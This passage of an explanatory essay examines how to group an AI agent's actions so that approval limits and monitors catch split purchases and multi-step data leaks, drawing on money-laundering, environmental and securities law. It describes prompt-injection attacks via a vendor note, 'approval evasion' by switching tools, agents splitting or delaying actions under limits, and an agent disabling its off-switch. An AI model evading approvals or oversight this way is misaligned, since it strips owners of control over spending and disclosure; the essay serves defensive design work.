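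Two features of the cash rule would carry over well. FinCEN asks banks to rely on what they learn in the ordinary course of business, so a bank doesn't have to investigate every pair of customers. And once a bank has decided that two businesses aren't independent, it adds up their transactions from then on. A firm could likewise keep a list of related sellers and update it when someone notices a shared bank account or address. The list would help less with a seller the agent has just found online, because the firm knows almost nothing about it.

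The other half of the rule, "by", is much less useful here. The same agent took every action in the log, so grouping by actor would combine the entire log.

### How many reports the cash rule produces

Banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million of these reports in fiscal 2025, or about 59,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They filed 20.5 million the year before.

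GAO found that from 2014 through 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to access about 5.4% of the reports filed in those years. Some agencies also download the data to their own systems. In 2023, agencies accessed less than 3% of the decade's reports by either method.

Much of the volume comes from the low limit. The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 limit for inflation. If it had, the limit would have been about $72,880 by 2023. GAO estimated that an inflation-adjusted limit would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

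Some of the banks and other filers that GAO interviewed found the rules on combining cash transactions unclear, and some law enforcement agencies said that large combined reports about unrelated parties weren't useful. Such reports are comparable to an AI agent's unnecessary requests for approval. GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the rules, and FinCEN agreed.

On the other side, FinCEN's figures show that 66.8% of the criminal investigations the tax authority opened in fiscal 2025 had a primary subject who appeared in a cash report, though this doesn't show that the report helped. Only 11.7% of the investigations began with any report to FinCEN, and 9.2% of those began with a cash report, or about 1% of all investigations.

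Combined reports do seem to matter within that small group. The IRS says that in at least 67% of its investigations based solely on a cash report, a primary subject had one or more combined reports of less than $20,000. A rule on single transactions would often miss this sort of activity, though it would still have produced some of those reports because one of the transactions was above $10,000 by itself.

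When a bank files a cash report, the customer's deposit goes ahead and the report sits in a database until someone searches for the name. But an agent that needs approval has to stop until a person answers. A grouping rule that works for cash reports can therefore be far too broad for approval requests that one owner has to answer.

### A running total for a shared resource

Firms already sort their spending into budgets and accounts, so grouping by resource usually needs less guesswork than grouping by counterparty. Grouping by resource also works for limits that aren't about money. For example, a rule could count the records an agent deletes from a customer database or the files it changes in one code repository.

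Resources can also have more than one name. Two file paths may lead to the same file, and a backup may contain the same customer records as the original database. If the software keeps a separate total for each name, the agent can read 400 records from the database and 400 from the backup without exceeding a limit of 500. ZTAC, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, identifies the object a request will reach before deciding whether to allow it, then checks that the operation reaches that object. This would handle two paths to one file, but it wouldn't settle whether a copy should count as the same dataset. That depends on whether the owner is worried about damage to the database or about who sees the records.

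The harder problem is that several agents may draw on one resource at once, and a running total can then fail, as it did with the two simultaneous $500 payments. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that may spend ten credits a day and has already spent nine. Two agents each want to transfer one credit, one from Alice's account and the other from Bob's. Both check the team's total before either has paid, and both find that one more credit would bring it to ten, which is within the limit. Both then make their transfers, which brings the team's total to eleven.

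Both checks were correct when the system made them. Peng and Wu call the failure stale authorization, because the system acts on a permission after the facts behind it have changed. Ordinary database safeguards may not prevent it, because they detect two operations that change the same record. These transfers change different accounts and share only the team's total.

To avoid this, Peng and Wu require the result to be one that the actions could have produced by happening one at a time in some order, with the system checking each against the total left by those before it. The actions can still overlap in practice. The two transfers fail this condition because whichever goes first brings the total to ten, and the other would then bring it to 11.

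The MasuGate prototype requires each rule and each action to declare which shared totals it reads or changes. When two actions declare the same total, the system keeps the second from running between the first one's check and its payment. Actions with no total in common can run at the same time. The guarantee fails if a declaration leaves out a total, or if someone changes a total outside the system, such as by editing the database directly.

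In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50, and MasuGate let through exactly 50. A system that checked the total and then paid, with nothing to keep the total from changing in between, let through about 79 on average. Cedar, an established policy engine, let through about 81 when the calling program looked up the total beforehand and passed it along.

A single lock on the whole system also stopped at 50, and it was slightly faster than MasuGate when each transfer took almost no time. When each transfer took an extra ten milliseconds, MasuGate handled 86 a second and the single lock 53, because the single lock made unrelated transfers wait for each other.

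### Approvals that go stale

Human review stretches the time between the check and the payment from milliseconds to minutes or days. In Peng and Wu's example, the first transfer goes to a person for approval when the team has spent nine credits. While it waits, the second transfer goes through and brings the total to ten. The person then gives the first transfer what Peng and Wu call a stale approval, one based on the old total of nine.

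They tested four ways of handling it. One transfer waited about a second for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one competing transfer from the same team's budget tried to go ahead.

| What the system does during the review | Unrelated transfers finished before the answer | Competing transfer | Approved transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks everything | 0 of 16 | Waits | Goes through |
| Locks nothing and checks again afterward | 16 of 16 | Goes through | Refused |
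| Holds the team's budget | 16 of 16 | Waits, then refused | Goes through |
| Reserves the amount | 16 of 16 | Refused at once | Goes through |

Checking again afterward keeps the total within the limit but wastes the person's answer. In a larger test with up to 64 teams, it invalidated every pending approval, while holding the budget and reserving the amount invalidated none. A reservation subtracts the amount from the available budget as soon as the request goes to the person, and restores it if they refuse.

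Reservations slowed unrelated transfers under heavy load. With 64 teams, 12.4% of these transfers finished during the one-second review when the system used reservations, compared with 18% when it checked again afterward. Peng and Wu attribute this to queues in the prototype and its database. The slowdown would matter less in an office where reviews take an hour, but the reserved money would also be unavailable for that hour.

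Peng and Wu's budgets are hard caps, so the competing transfer is refused. With an approval limit, the agent would instead have to ask the owner about that transfer too. For example, a budget might have a $1,000 approval limit, a running total of $500, and a $600 purchase waiting for approval when another agent wants to spend $300 from it.

If the system reserves the $600, the new purchase would bring the total to $1,400, so the second agent asks. If the owner then refuses the $600 purchase, the second agent didn't need to ask, because the total would have been only $800. If the system doesn't reserve the $600, the $300 purchase goes through without approval. The owner then approves the $600 purchase based on a request that lists the new total as $1,100, when it will actually be $1,400.

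Reserving the money seems better in most cases, since the owner at least gets correct figures. A deadline would keep a forgotten request from tying up a budget for long. AESP's review requests expire after 30 minutes by default, though that would be too short for an owner at lunch.

Peng and Wu also ran a simulated purchasing system with 256 jobs, each of which had to stay within a daily cost limit, a team budget and the available stock. They compared MasuGate with two existing tools for governing agents:

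- **Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit** completed 71.6 jobs on average, of which 59 were valid.
- **Omnigent** completed 107.6, of which 66.2 were valid.
- **MasuGate** completed 70.6, all of them valid.

The Microsoft toolkit never exceeded an agent's daily cost limit, because it checks and charges that total in a single step. The agents shared the team budgets and the stock, which the toolkit checked before the delay and updated afterward. In every run, it overdrew one team budget and one stock total.

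The programs in this test followed scripts and contained no language model. Peng and Wu also concentrated half of the demand on a few teams and items to create conflicts, so a small firm with two agents would see far fewer. The test does show that the problem can occur even when no agent misbehaves.

A larger limitation for purchases is that MasuGate protects only totals and effects that one database controls, and the sellers in the purchasing log are outside companies. Peng and Wu suggest reserving the money before contacting the outside service and settling the reservation once the outcome is known, but they leave building this to future work.

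### Sharing a limit among several agents

Keeping totals up to date doesn't help if there is no shared total. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. This would happen even if the second agent bought its item a week later, because it would still be within its own limit. A retry after a timeout can also lead to a second purchase.

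Zhou and Zhang's remedy is a single record of how much of the task's limit remains. Before buying, an agent reserves part of what remains. The system has to check the record and make the reservation in one indivisible step, so that if both agents try to reserve the last item, only the first to ask gets it.

A designer therefore has to decide which actions, and whose, go into a total. The firm in the purchasing log might, for example, use four agents. Three make up the office team. The first buys the monitors and the subscription, the second buys the desks and the paper, and the third buys the chairs and pays the plumber. The fourth agent handles travel and buys the conference ticket.

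| Total kept for | Agents ask before | Needless escalations | Undertakings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent | Subscription | None | Fit-out |
| Each team | Desks, paper, chairs, plumber, subscription | Paper, plumber | None |
| All agents together | Everything except the monitors | Paper, ticket, plumber | None |

If the firm keeps a separate total for each agent, the fit-out gets through because no agent buys more than one part of it. The second agent reaches $900 and the third reaches $990. Limits for each agent add up just as limits for each seller do, so a firm that adds agents also raises its combined limit, perhaps without noticing.

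The wider totals catch the fit-out but also count everything else. A better method is to count all the agents together but keep a separate total for each budget. The firm would then get the same result as in the budget row of the first table, however it divided the work.

Splitting the limit is a simpler alternative that needs no shared record. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library in which an agent that hands work to another agent also hands over part of its budget. The library subtracts that part from the first agent's budget, so the two can't spend the same allowance twice. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by handing over a negative amount. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version.

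Fixed shares work better for limiting total spending than for deciding which purchases need approval. If the firm split its $1,000 equally, each agent would have $250, and the agents would have to ask about all seven purchases in the log. The $300 plumbing job would need approval even in a week when the firm bought nothing else.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) instead starts each new agent with its parent's budget use already on its record. The budget measures potential damage, but it works like a budget for money. If the parent has used $400 of a $1,000 limit, a sub-agent has at most $600 left, and any agent it delegates to has no more than that. Muruaga proves that what an agent can affect never grows as work passes down the chain.

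The proof covers one chain at a time. If the parent creates two sub-agents, each is at the end of its own chain. Each could spend $600 unless the system also counts what the other has spent, which would bring total spending to $1,600. Zhou and Zhang's two purchasing agents have the same problem, but with items instead of money.

AESP closes this gap by also charging a sub-agent's spending to its parent. It sets aside the sub-agent's limit from what the parent has left, so the whole group can't exceed the first agent's limits. An agent needs the owner's signature to create a sub-agent, and the sub-agent's requests always go to the owner for approval, not the parent. Otherwise an agent close to its limit could start a new agent with a spending total of zero, or approve the excess itself.

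## Grouping by shared effect

Grouping by effect treats steps as one action when they together produce one outcome, no matter which tools the agent used, when it used them or whom it paid. In the purchasing log, buying the monitors, desks and chairs counts as one action because together they furnish an office. Call 7 alone creates a $1,140 debt, although the payment request shows only $95.

Grouping this log by effect can give the same result as grouping it by project. The two criteria differ when an agent's actions do something other than what the agent meant or recorded. If the agent files the monitors under "Software", the recorded purpose changes, but the monitors still end up on the new desks. Call 8 has the same purpose as call 7, but it either does nothing or adds a second year of software, depending on how Cloud handles the retry.

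Steps with unrelated purposes can also share an effect. Suppose the firm had $4,000 in the bank on the first Monday and owed $1,000 in wages that Friday. After buying the chairs, it would have $1,530 left, and buying the conference ticket would leave $880. An owner worried about paying wages would want the agent to stop before buying the ticket, even though the ticket has nothing to do with the fit-out.

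Grouping by effect is difficult because a payment request has no field for its effect. The software has to infer the effect from the call and everything the agent has already done. This is easiest when the effect occurs inside a computer system, so some of the most developed work is about data.

### A permitted step with a forbidden result

A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the mail tool and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. But sending the file would give the auditor the invoice rows that the user wanted to withhold.

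*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognize it only by relating the last step to earlier ones. A transfer to a banned recipient is a local violation, which is visible in the call itself.

Their system keeps a record of each file's lineage, meaning the sources it came from. A recorder outside the agent's control logs the calls the agent makes, with their actual arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's own account of them. The system uses these logs to build a graph with three kinds of link: "derived from", "copied to" and "granted access to". When the agent reads inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ and writes a new file *z*′, the new file inherits the history of every input:

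*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

Here *L*(*z*) is the set of sources in the history of *z*. The agent may have read the raw rows without using them, but the record keeps them anyway so a sensitive source can't drop out.

Before a consequential call, a monitor works out the combined effect of the call and the steps behind it, and compares that effect with the user's original restriction. It returns one of three verdicts:

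- **Unknown:** the record lacks something the monitor needs to judge the call.
- **Violation:** the record is complete, and the effect would break the restriction.
- **Allowed:** the record is complete, and the effect would not break the restriction.

The monitor checks for missing evidence first, so a known gap in the record doesn't count as permission.

The monitor can't decide the auditor's case from ancestry alone. A file that contains only totals also descends from the raw rows, because the agent has to read the invoices to add them up. The monitor therefore also has to consider how the agent derived the file.

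A numerical limit would make this harder. For example, a company might want to require approval for any release of more than 500 customer records. If the rule counted every record in a file's history, the agent would have to ask for approval needlessly before releasing a file that contained only one average, calculated from 2,000 customers' records.

### What the approver sees

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether people make better decisions when the approval prompt describes the combined effect. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four prompts. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

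| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next step | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

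Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two prompts contained the same facts, so the difference between them measures the effect of assembling those facts for the reader. After statistical adjustment, the combined statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the statement may not have reduced unsafe approvals at all. Volunteers decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log.

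The combined statement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt. The sample is small, but these are the cases where a reviewer most needs help. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for such cases, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

For the office fit-out, a prompt of this kind would show that the desks bring the project's total to $1,640, including $880 the agent has already spent on monitors. An ordinary prompt would show only the agent's request to pay South $760.

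### How often the monitor is right

In the study of volunteers, the statements about combined effects were correct. A deployed monitor would have to work out those effects itself, so Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately on 120 violations, five scripted variants of each of 24 attack templates. It detected 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On 120 matching legitimate cases, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

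The monitor then served as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. Without the gate, an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, carried out unsafe actions in 43.3% of 120 runs with an attack. With the gate, it did so in 5.0%. The agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks with the gate, 100 of 120 instead of 104.

The full monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations. It detected 48 without the lineage links and 16 without any stored history. When it couldn't compare effects with the user's restriction, it detected 30, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. A good record of effects is therefore of limited use unless the system can compare it with what the user wants to restrict.

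The monitor did worse when attackers adapted to it (60 of 80) or when some events were missing from the record (51 of 80). With events missing, blocking every unknown also lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 76.7%. Zhou and Zhang point out that one call can set off further effects in external services. Those services may not report the effects, so missing events would be common in practice. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknowns to a person, with a note of what is missing, instead of blocking them.

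Lineage is also less useful for purchases than for files. The chairs don't derive from the desks, so nothing in the graph connects the two orders directly. If the agent had worked from a furniture list, both orders would descend from that list and the software could group them. But if the agent took all its jobs from the owner's inbox, every purchase in the log would share the inbox as an ancestor.

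### Tying approval to a capability

A simpler approach groups calls by the capability they use, without needing the full history. A company might require approval before its agent emails anyone outside. The agent could instead share a document with an outsider's account, disclosing the same information without an email. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calls this approval evasion. Tallam proposes attaching the approval requirement to a capability, such as disclosing information to outsiders, so that any call that needs the capability triggers an escalation.

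In Tallam's design, one component makes this decision, and the company's existing controls on networks, identities, devices and data enforce it. The decision doesn't depend on the agent's motives, so the rule would work just as well if the agent had chosen the shared document for convenience.

Requiring approval for the capability to commit the firm to future payments would work well for the subscription. Call 7 needs that capability and calls 1 to 6 don't, so the agent would ask about the subscription without having to add up purchases. The fit-out is harder because a capability doesn't reflect how much is spent. Every purchase needs the capability to spend money, so requiring approval for that would stop all eight calls. The firm would still need a running total and a way to decide which purchases belong in it.

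Capabilities alone also don't capture combinations. An agent may be allowed to read an internal document and to write to outsiders, but not to send outsiders the document's contents. Tallam handles this with rules about the session's history. For example, a rule can forbid an agent to send anything outside for the rest of the session once it has read confidential material. This prevents the leak, but it also blocks an unrelated message to a caterer. Hossain and colleagues' lineage record could be used to distinguish the leak from the message to the caterer, provided the agent hadn't read the confidential file while writing to the caterer.

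Someone also has to list every capability that each tool uses. An agent can share meeting notes through a calendar tool by pasting them into an invitation, even though the tool may look harmless. Tallam gives structural arguments for the design rather than formal proofs, and has tested the core of the policy engine but not the full system with a live agent.

### Connected and cumulative actions

For decades, environmental law has had to group projects by their effects. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) dates the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) to 1970. The act requires US federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of what they do, and major actions with significant effects need a full environmental impact statement. An agency could therefore try to avoid writing one by dividing a highway into sections, each too short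 to have a significant effect.

The Council on Environmental Quality oversees federal environmental reviews. Its rule *40 CFR 1502.4* (2016) required a single impact statement for proposals that were "in effect, a single course of action". Related rules described three kinds of action that might belong together.

The first kind was connected actions. The US Army's version, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), lists several signs that actions are connected. One action may automatically trigger another, one may be unable to proceed without the other, or both may be parts of a larger action that justifies them. The first sign would group the subscription's twelve payments, because signing up triggers them all. The last would group the desks and chairs but leave it unclear whether the monitors belong with them, as the European definition of a "work" does.

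The Council on Environmental Quality (2007) defined cumulative actions as those that have a significant impact when viewed together, even if they have no other connection. It also had a third category, similar actions, which share features such as timing or geography. Agencies had some discretion over whether to assess similar actions in one statement.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Part 1508* counted past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions toward a cumulative impact, regardless of who carried them out. This suits a river, because the total pollution harms the fish, whichever factories it comes from. It also suits the firm's bank balance, since whether the firm can pay wages depends on what its staff spend as well as what the agent spends. But if the owner wants to hear only about projects, this definition is far too broad, because it would group everything in the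 log together.

"Shared effect" can therefore mean that steps depend on one another or that they add to the same total. The fit-out needs the first meaning and the wages need the second. A designer who doesn't choose between them may write a rule that works in one case but causes constant needless escalations in the other.

Even with these categories, agencies had no clear rule for every case, according to *What Are You Looking At?*, a legal guide to the scope of NEPA reviews. The scope of a review varied with the project, the type of approval and the agency. In July 2020, the council revised its definitions of "cumulative impact" and "effects" in the Federal Register's *Update to the Regulations Implementing the Procedural Provisions of the National Environmental*.

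In Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far a review must follow a project's effects. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had found that the board failed to disclose foreseeable effects upstream and downstream of the railway, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0. It held that the law did not require the board to consider the effects of other projects separate from the railway in time or place, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

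Spencer Fane's *The National Environmental Policy Act's Scope Is Limited, U.S. Supreme Court Rules* lists among the Court's reasons that the effects of future oil development were speculative and that future projects would need approval from other authorities. The second reason suggests what an AI agent can leave out of a request. Omitting a later step does little harm if that step will get its own review. But in the fit-out, the request about the desks should still include the chairs. At $690, the chairs would never reach the owner separately, so this request may be her only chance to consider them.

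The Court also told judges to defer to agencies about where to draw a "manageable line", so an agency whose decision is under review has broad latitude over the scope of the review. The equivalent here would be letting the AI agent decide which of its later purchases to mention. It would be better for the owner, or whoever sets up the agent, to draw that line in advance.

### Adding up small impacts

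Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, have tried to limit an agent's effects without listing them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes an early method that penalizes an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been.

Attainable utility preservation uses a more general measure. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals and measure how much each action changes its ability to achieve them:

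penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Breaking a vase changes the reward the agent could expect on every goal that involves the vase, so it gets a large penalty even if nobody thought to forbid it. In small simulated worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to produce cautious behavior.

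The formula compares acting with not acting at each step, instead of comparing the world with one where the agent never acted. Turner and colleagues chose this to keep the agent from undoing its own work to lower its penalty. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the penalty depends on how far the world differs from one where the robot never acted, the robot can collect the reward and then throw the vase away to reduce the penalty.

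But comparing a single step can understate a delayed effect. In another example, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch immediately seems to change very little, because an agent that does nothing at the first step can still disable it at the second. With the paper's usual setting for how much future rewards count, the penalty is 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being shut down. The basic version of the method failed this test. Simulating several more steps of inaction after each choice gives the larger penalty. A limit on single payments similarly understates the subscription's cost by counting it as $95.

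Turner's original proposal, on the site TurnTrout, dealt directly with many small steps. It scores a plan by how well it achieves the agent's goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus the sum of its penalties:

score = *u* − Σₖ penaltyₖ / (*N* × unit)

The unit is the impact of a trivial action, such as making one paperclip, and *N* is the number of units the agent may use. Once the penalties exceed *N* units, the score falls below zero and doing nothing is better. Past penalties still count when the agent makes a new plan, so the total doesn't reset after every step.

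Under this rule, an agent gains nothing by splitting an action into smaller steps. If an action reduces the agent's ability to achieve some goal from 10 to 4, the change is 6. If the agent gets there in two steps that pass through 7, the changes are 3 and 3, which still total 6. If the steps pass through 12, the changes are 2 and 8, which total 10. By the triangle inequality, splitting an action can never lower the total.

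However, the total can exceed the final effect. If a purchasing rule worked this way, buying $880 of monitors and returning them would count as $1,760, even though the firm's net spending would be zero. Turner mentioned suggestions that the penalty shouldn't depend on the size of the steps, but left the question open. The sum also includes everything the agent does within a fixed period, related or not. Turner suggested a period as long as 100 years, and noted that an agent might delay an effect until after the period ended. An agent could get around a daily spending limit in the same way, by delaying a purchase until after midnight.

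In a 2020 follow-up published on TurnTrout, Turner changed the formula to penalize only increases in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, but acknowledged in an appendix that a capable agent might still get around the comparison with inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to language-model agents by replacing the extra goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models.

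*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also uses a shared budget but measures risk directly. Each step has a safety cost, which the system subtracts from one budget for the whole workflow, so a risky early step leaves less room for later ones. The system then estimates the next step's risk and checks whether it fits within the remaining budget.

The estimate concentrates on the worst outcomes. For example, if a step has a 95% chance of costing nothing and a 5% chance of costing 10, its average cost is 0.5. But the average over the worst tenth of outcomes is 5. If 3 units remain in the budget, the step passes a check on the overall average and fails one on the worst tenth. (Pan and colleagues give the very worst outcomes extra weight, which would make the figure higher still.)

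In tests with Llama3-70B, this method reduced the success rate of attacks from 45.5% to 13.95% when they were hidden in material the agent read. For attacks in the prompt itself, the rate fell from 87.75% to 43.5%, which is still high. The budget covers one workflow, so it doesn't show whether two risky steps belong to the same undertaking. That is acceptable if the principal is worried about total risk, but the firm's owner couldn't use the budget to identify which purchases make up the fit-out.

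### Effects that spread or appear late

An action's effects can continue indefinitely. The furnished office lets the firm hire two people, who need laptops, and the extra staff may later need a larger office. Counting all of this when the agent orders desks would make the approval request long and mostly guesswork. A practical rule could count only effects that the system can predict when the agent acts and that no later approval will cover. The chairs would count because the agent already plans to buy them and they fall below the approval limit, but the larger office wouldn't because the owner would have to sign the lease herself.

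Some effects become clear only after the agent has acted. The firm may not learn that it has two subscriptions until the second invoice arrives. Stopping the agent may not stop the effects. Zhou and Zhang note that a second agent can keep working after the first has changed its plan, and that a saved copy of data can outlast the permission to read the original.

One response is Overman and Bayati's method, which makes the agent more cautious after a harmful outcome and less cautious after a safe one. Under the method's assumptions, this keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below a chosen target. That may be enough for an agent that makes thousands of small, similar decisions. It is much less reassuring for a firm fitting out one office, because a low average doesn't protect it from one expensive mistake.

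Tallam instead sorts actions by whether the system can undo them. Actions it can't undo, such as sending an email, need explicit authorization in the policy. An owner could apply the same distinction to purchases, requiring approval before a nonrefundable order and reviewing refundable ones afterward. If she refused the desks after the agent had bought the monitors, the firm could still return the monitors. The agent would have to bring her the whole fit-out before the shop's return period ended.

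## Legal tests that combine several criteria

Grouping by budget added the plumber to the office fit-out, and grouping by seller added the printer paper to the monitors. The two criteria lead to different mistakes, so a designer might hope to do better by using both. A rule can add calls together only when they match on every criterion, or whenever they match on at least one. Laws often use a third method and give someone a list of factors to weigh in each case.

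### All or any

A rule that groups calls only when they meet every criterion makes smaller groups than any single criterion would. If every call adds to its group's total and approvals don't reset that total, a smaller group can't reach the limit sooner, so the agent asks less often. It makes fewer needless escalations but misses more necessary ones. A rule that groups calls when they meet any one criterion makes larger groups and has the opposite effect.

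The table shows how three combined rules apply to the purchasing log. As before, totals measure money committed, approval doesn't reset them, and the retry counts as a repeat. A week runs from Monday to Sunday.

| Rule | Agent asks before | Needless escalations | Undertakings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same budget and same week | Desks, chairs, plumber, subscription | Plumber | None |
| Same budget and same seller | Subscription | None | Fit-out |
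| Same budget or same seller | Desks, paper, chairs, plumber, subscription | Paper, plumber | None |

Grouping purchases by week as well as by budget changes nothing in this log, because all the Facilities charges fell in the first week. It helps later, since the total resets each Monday and the agent can buy a light bulb in December without asking. But the outcome now depends on when the agent makes each purchase. If it had delayed the desks by one week and the chairs by two, the monitors and the plumber would have brought Facilities to $1,180 in the first week. The agent would have asked about the plumber, but the entire fit-out would have gone through without approval.

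Requiring both the same budget and the same seller avoids the two needless requests, but it misses the fit-out because the agent used three sellers. Accepting either match catches both undertakings but brings back both needless requests.

Anyone writing a rule with "or" also has to decide whether two purchases can be linked through a third. Suppose the agent next buys a $20 box of pens from a new shop and charges it to Supplies. If the software keeps one total for each budget and one for each seller, the pens bring Supplies to $160, and the agent doesn't ask. If the software follows chains of links, it groups the pens with the paper because they share a budget, the paper with the monitors because they share a seller, and the monitors with everything else in Facilities. The pens bring that group's total to $2,790, and the agent has to ask. Over a year, chains like this could connect nearly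 everything the firm buys.

### Linked transactions in EU law

EU anti-money-laundering law requires banks, currency exchanges, notaries and many other businesses to check who their customers are. For a one-off customer, the duty generally begins at €10,000, with lower thresholds for some sectors, such as €1,000 for money transfers. Three transactions of €4,000 would each fall below the €10,000 threshold, so the law counts "linked" transactions together.

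A 2024 regulation defines these as two or more transactions, within a certain period, that have the same or a similar "origin, destination and purpose" or are alike in some other way that matters. The definition combines both methods, because the transactions must always fall within the period but can be linked either by origin, destination and purpose together or by another characteristic that matters.

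The EU's anti-money-laundering authority (AMLA) had to specify the details. Article 3 of its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships, occasional transactions* (February 2026) lists the minimum factors businesses must consider.

| Part of the definition | Criteria in the February draft |
|---|---|
| Similar origin and destination | The same person made or received the payments. The customers are relatives, business partners or companies in one group, or they act in concert. They use the same digital infrastructure or the same intermediaries. |
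| Similar purpose | The payments belong to the same purchase. |
| Other relevant characteristics | The transactions share features, such as money moving in a circle. They go through different branches or agents of one business, or through its loyalty program. One can't be completed until another has been. |
| A specific period | A short time, which depends on the business. For currency exchanges, money remittance and some cryptocurrency services, it is a rolling month. |

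Several of these would be useful for an approval limit. According to AMLA, payments belong to the same purchase if they share an invoice, booking number or order, or if they are instalments. The subscription's twelve payments would therefore form one $1,140 purchase. The fit-out would not count as one purchase under this test because it has three orders and three invoices, although the desks and chairs could be linked through the common owner of South and East.

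The first criterion is far too broad for an agent. The same firm made every payment in the log, so every pair of calls meets it. The word "by" caused the same problem in the US cash-reporting rule. The payments for the monitors and the paper also went to the same seller. If a business linked two transactions whenever they met any one criterion, it would link nearly all of them.

AMLA says that meeting a criterion does not automatically make transactions linked, and that transactions can be linked without meeting any of them. Whether they are linked depends on the definition in the regulation, which the criteria only help a business apply. A business doesn't have to collect new information from customers just to check the criteria, but it has to use what it has or should have. Examples are the IP addresses that a cryptocurrency service already sees, or a clerk's observation that several people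 who came in together seem to be coordinating.

AMLA considered detailed rules for each sector but decided that they would adapt badly to new kinds of business and could make the thresholds easier to get around. It also rejected using only general criteria, because supervisors had found that some sectors applied the idea of linked transactions inconsistently. As a compromise, the draft sets general criteria for everyone and a fixed one-month period for the sectors where identifying these transactions had caused the most trouble.

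The European Banking Federation objected that several of the criteria were too broad or too vague and would produce excessive false positives (EBF, 2026). It wanted them to be indicators of risk, not automatic triggers. The draft already describes them in much the same way, so part of the dispute is probably about how banks will apply the criteria in practice. A bank that worries about a supervisor criticizing it later has a reason to treat every match as a link, even if the draft doesn't require that.

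AFME (2026), the response of a trade association for banks in wholesale markets, identified three problems with the wording. "The same digital infrastructure" could mean a shared phone, which is decent evidence that two customers are connected, or the same banking app, which millions of strangers use. "Information available" could cover everything a large bank holds in any system in any country. A duty to "take into account" a list of criteria leaves unclear how a bank should balance them when they conflict. AFME nevertheless opposed adding more criteria, and asked for worked examples and a limit to information reasonably available in the normal course of business.

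Luxembourg's bankers' association asked that only meaningful connections between transactions count, not purely technical ones (ABBL, 2026). Germany's chamber of tax advisers pointed out that neither the regulation nor the draft defines a "transaction" (BStBK, 2026). A tax adviser mostly gives advice and files documents, so it isn't obvious what there is to link. An approval system has the same problem when one purchase takes three tool calls and only the last includes an amount.

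On 1 October 2026, AMLA announced that it had finalized this standard and two others and sent them to the European Commission, which still has to adopt them. The proposed start date is now six months after the standard enters into force, instead of 10 July 2027 as in the February draft. Football clubs and agents have until July 2029.

### From five factors to a 30-day gap

US securities law has moved away from weighing factors. A company that sells shares or bonds must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless an exemption applies. Some exemptions forbid advertising or restrict who can invest, so a company might divide one offering into several that each seem to qualify. Treating them as a single offering is called integration.

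From the early 1960s, the SEC used five factors to decide whether to integrate two offerings:

- whether they were part of a single plan of financing
- whether they involved the same class of securities
- whether they took place at about the same time
- whether the company received the same type of payment
- whether they served the same general purpose

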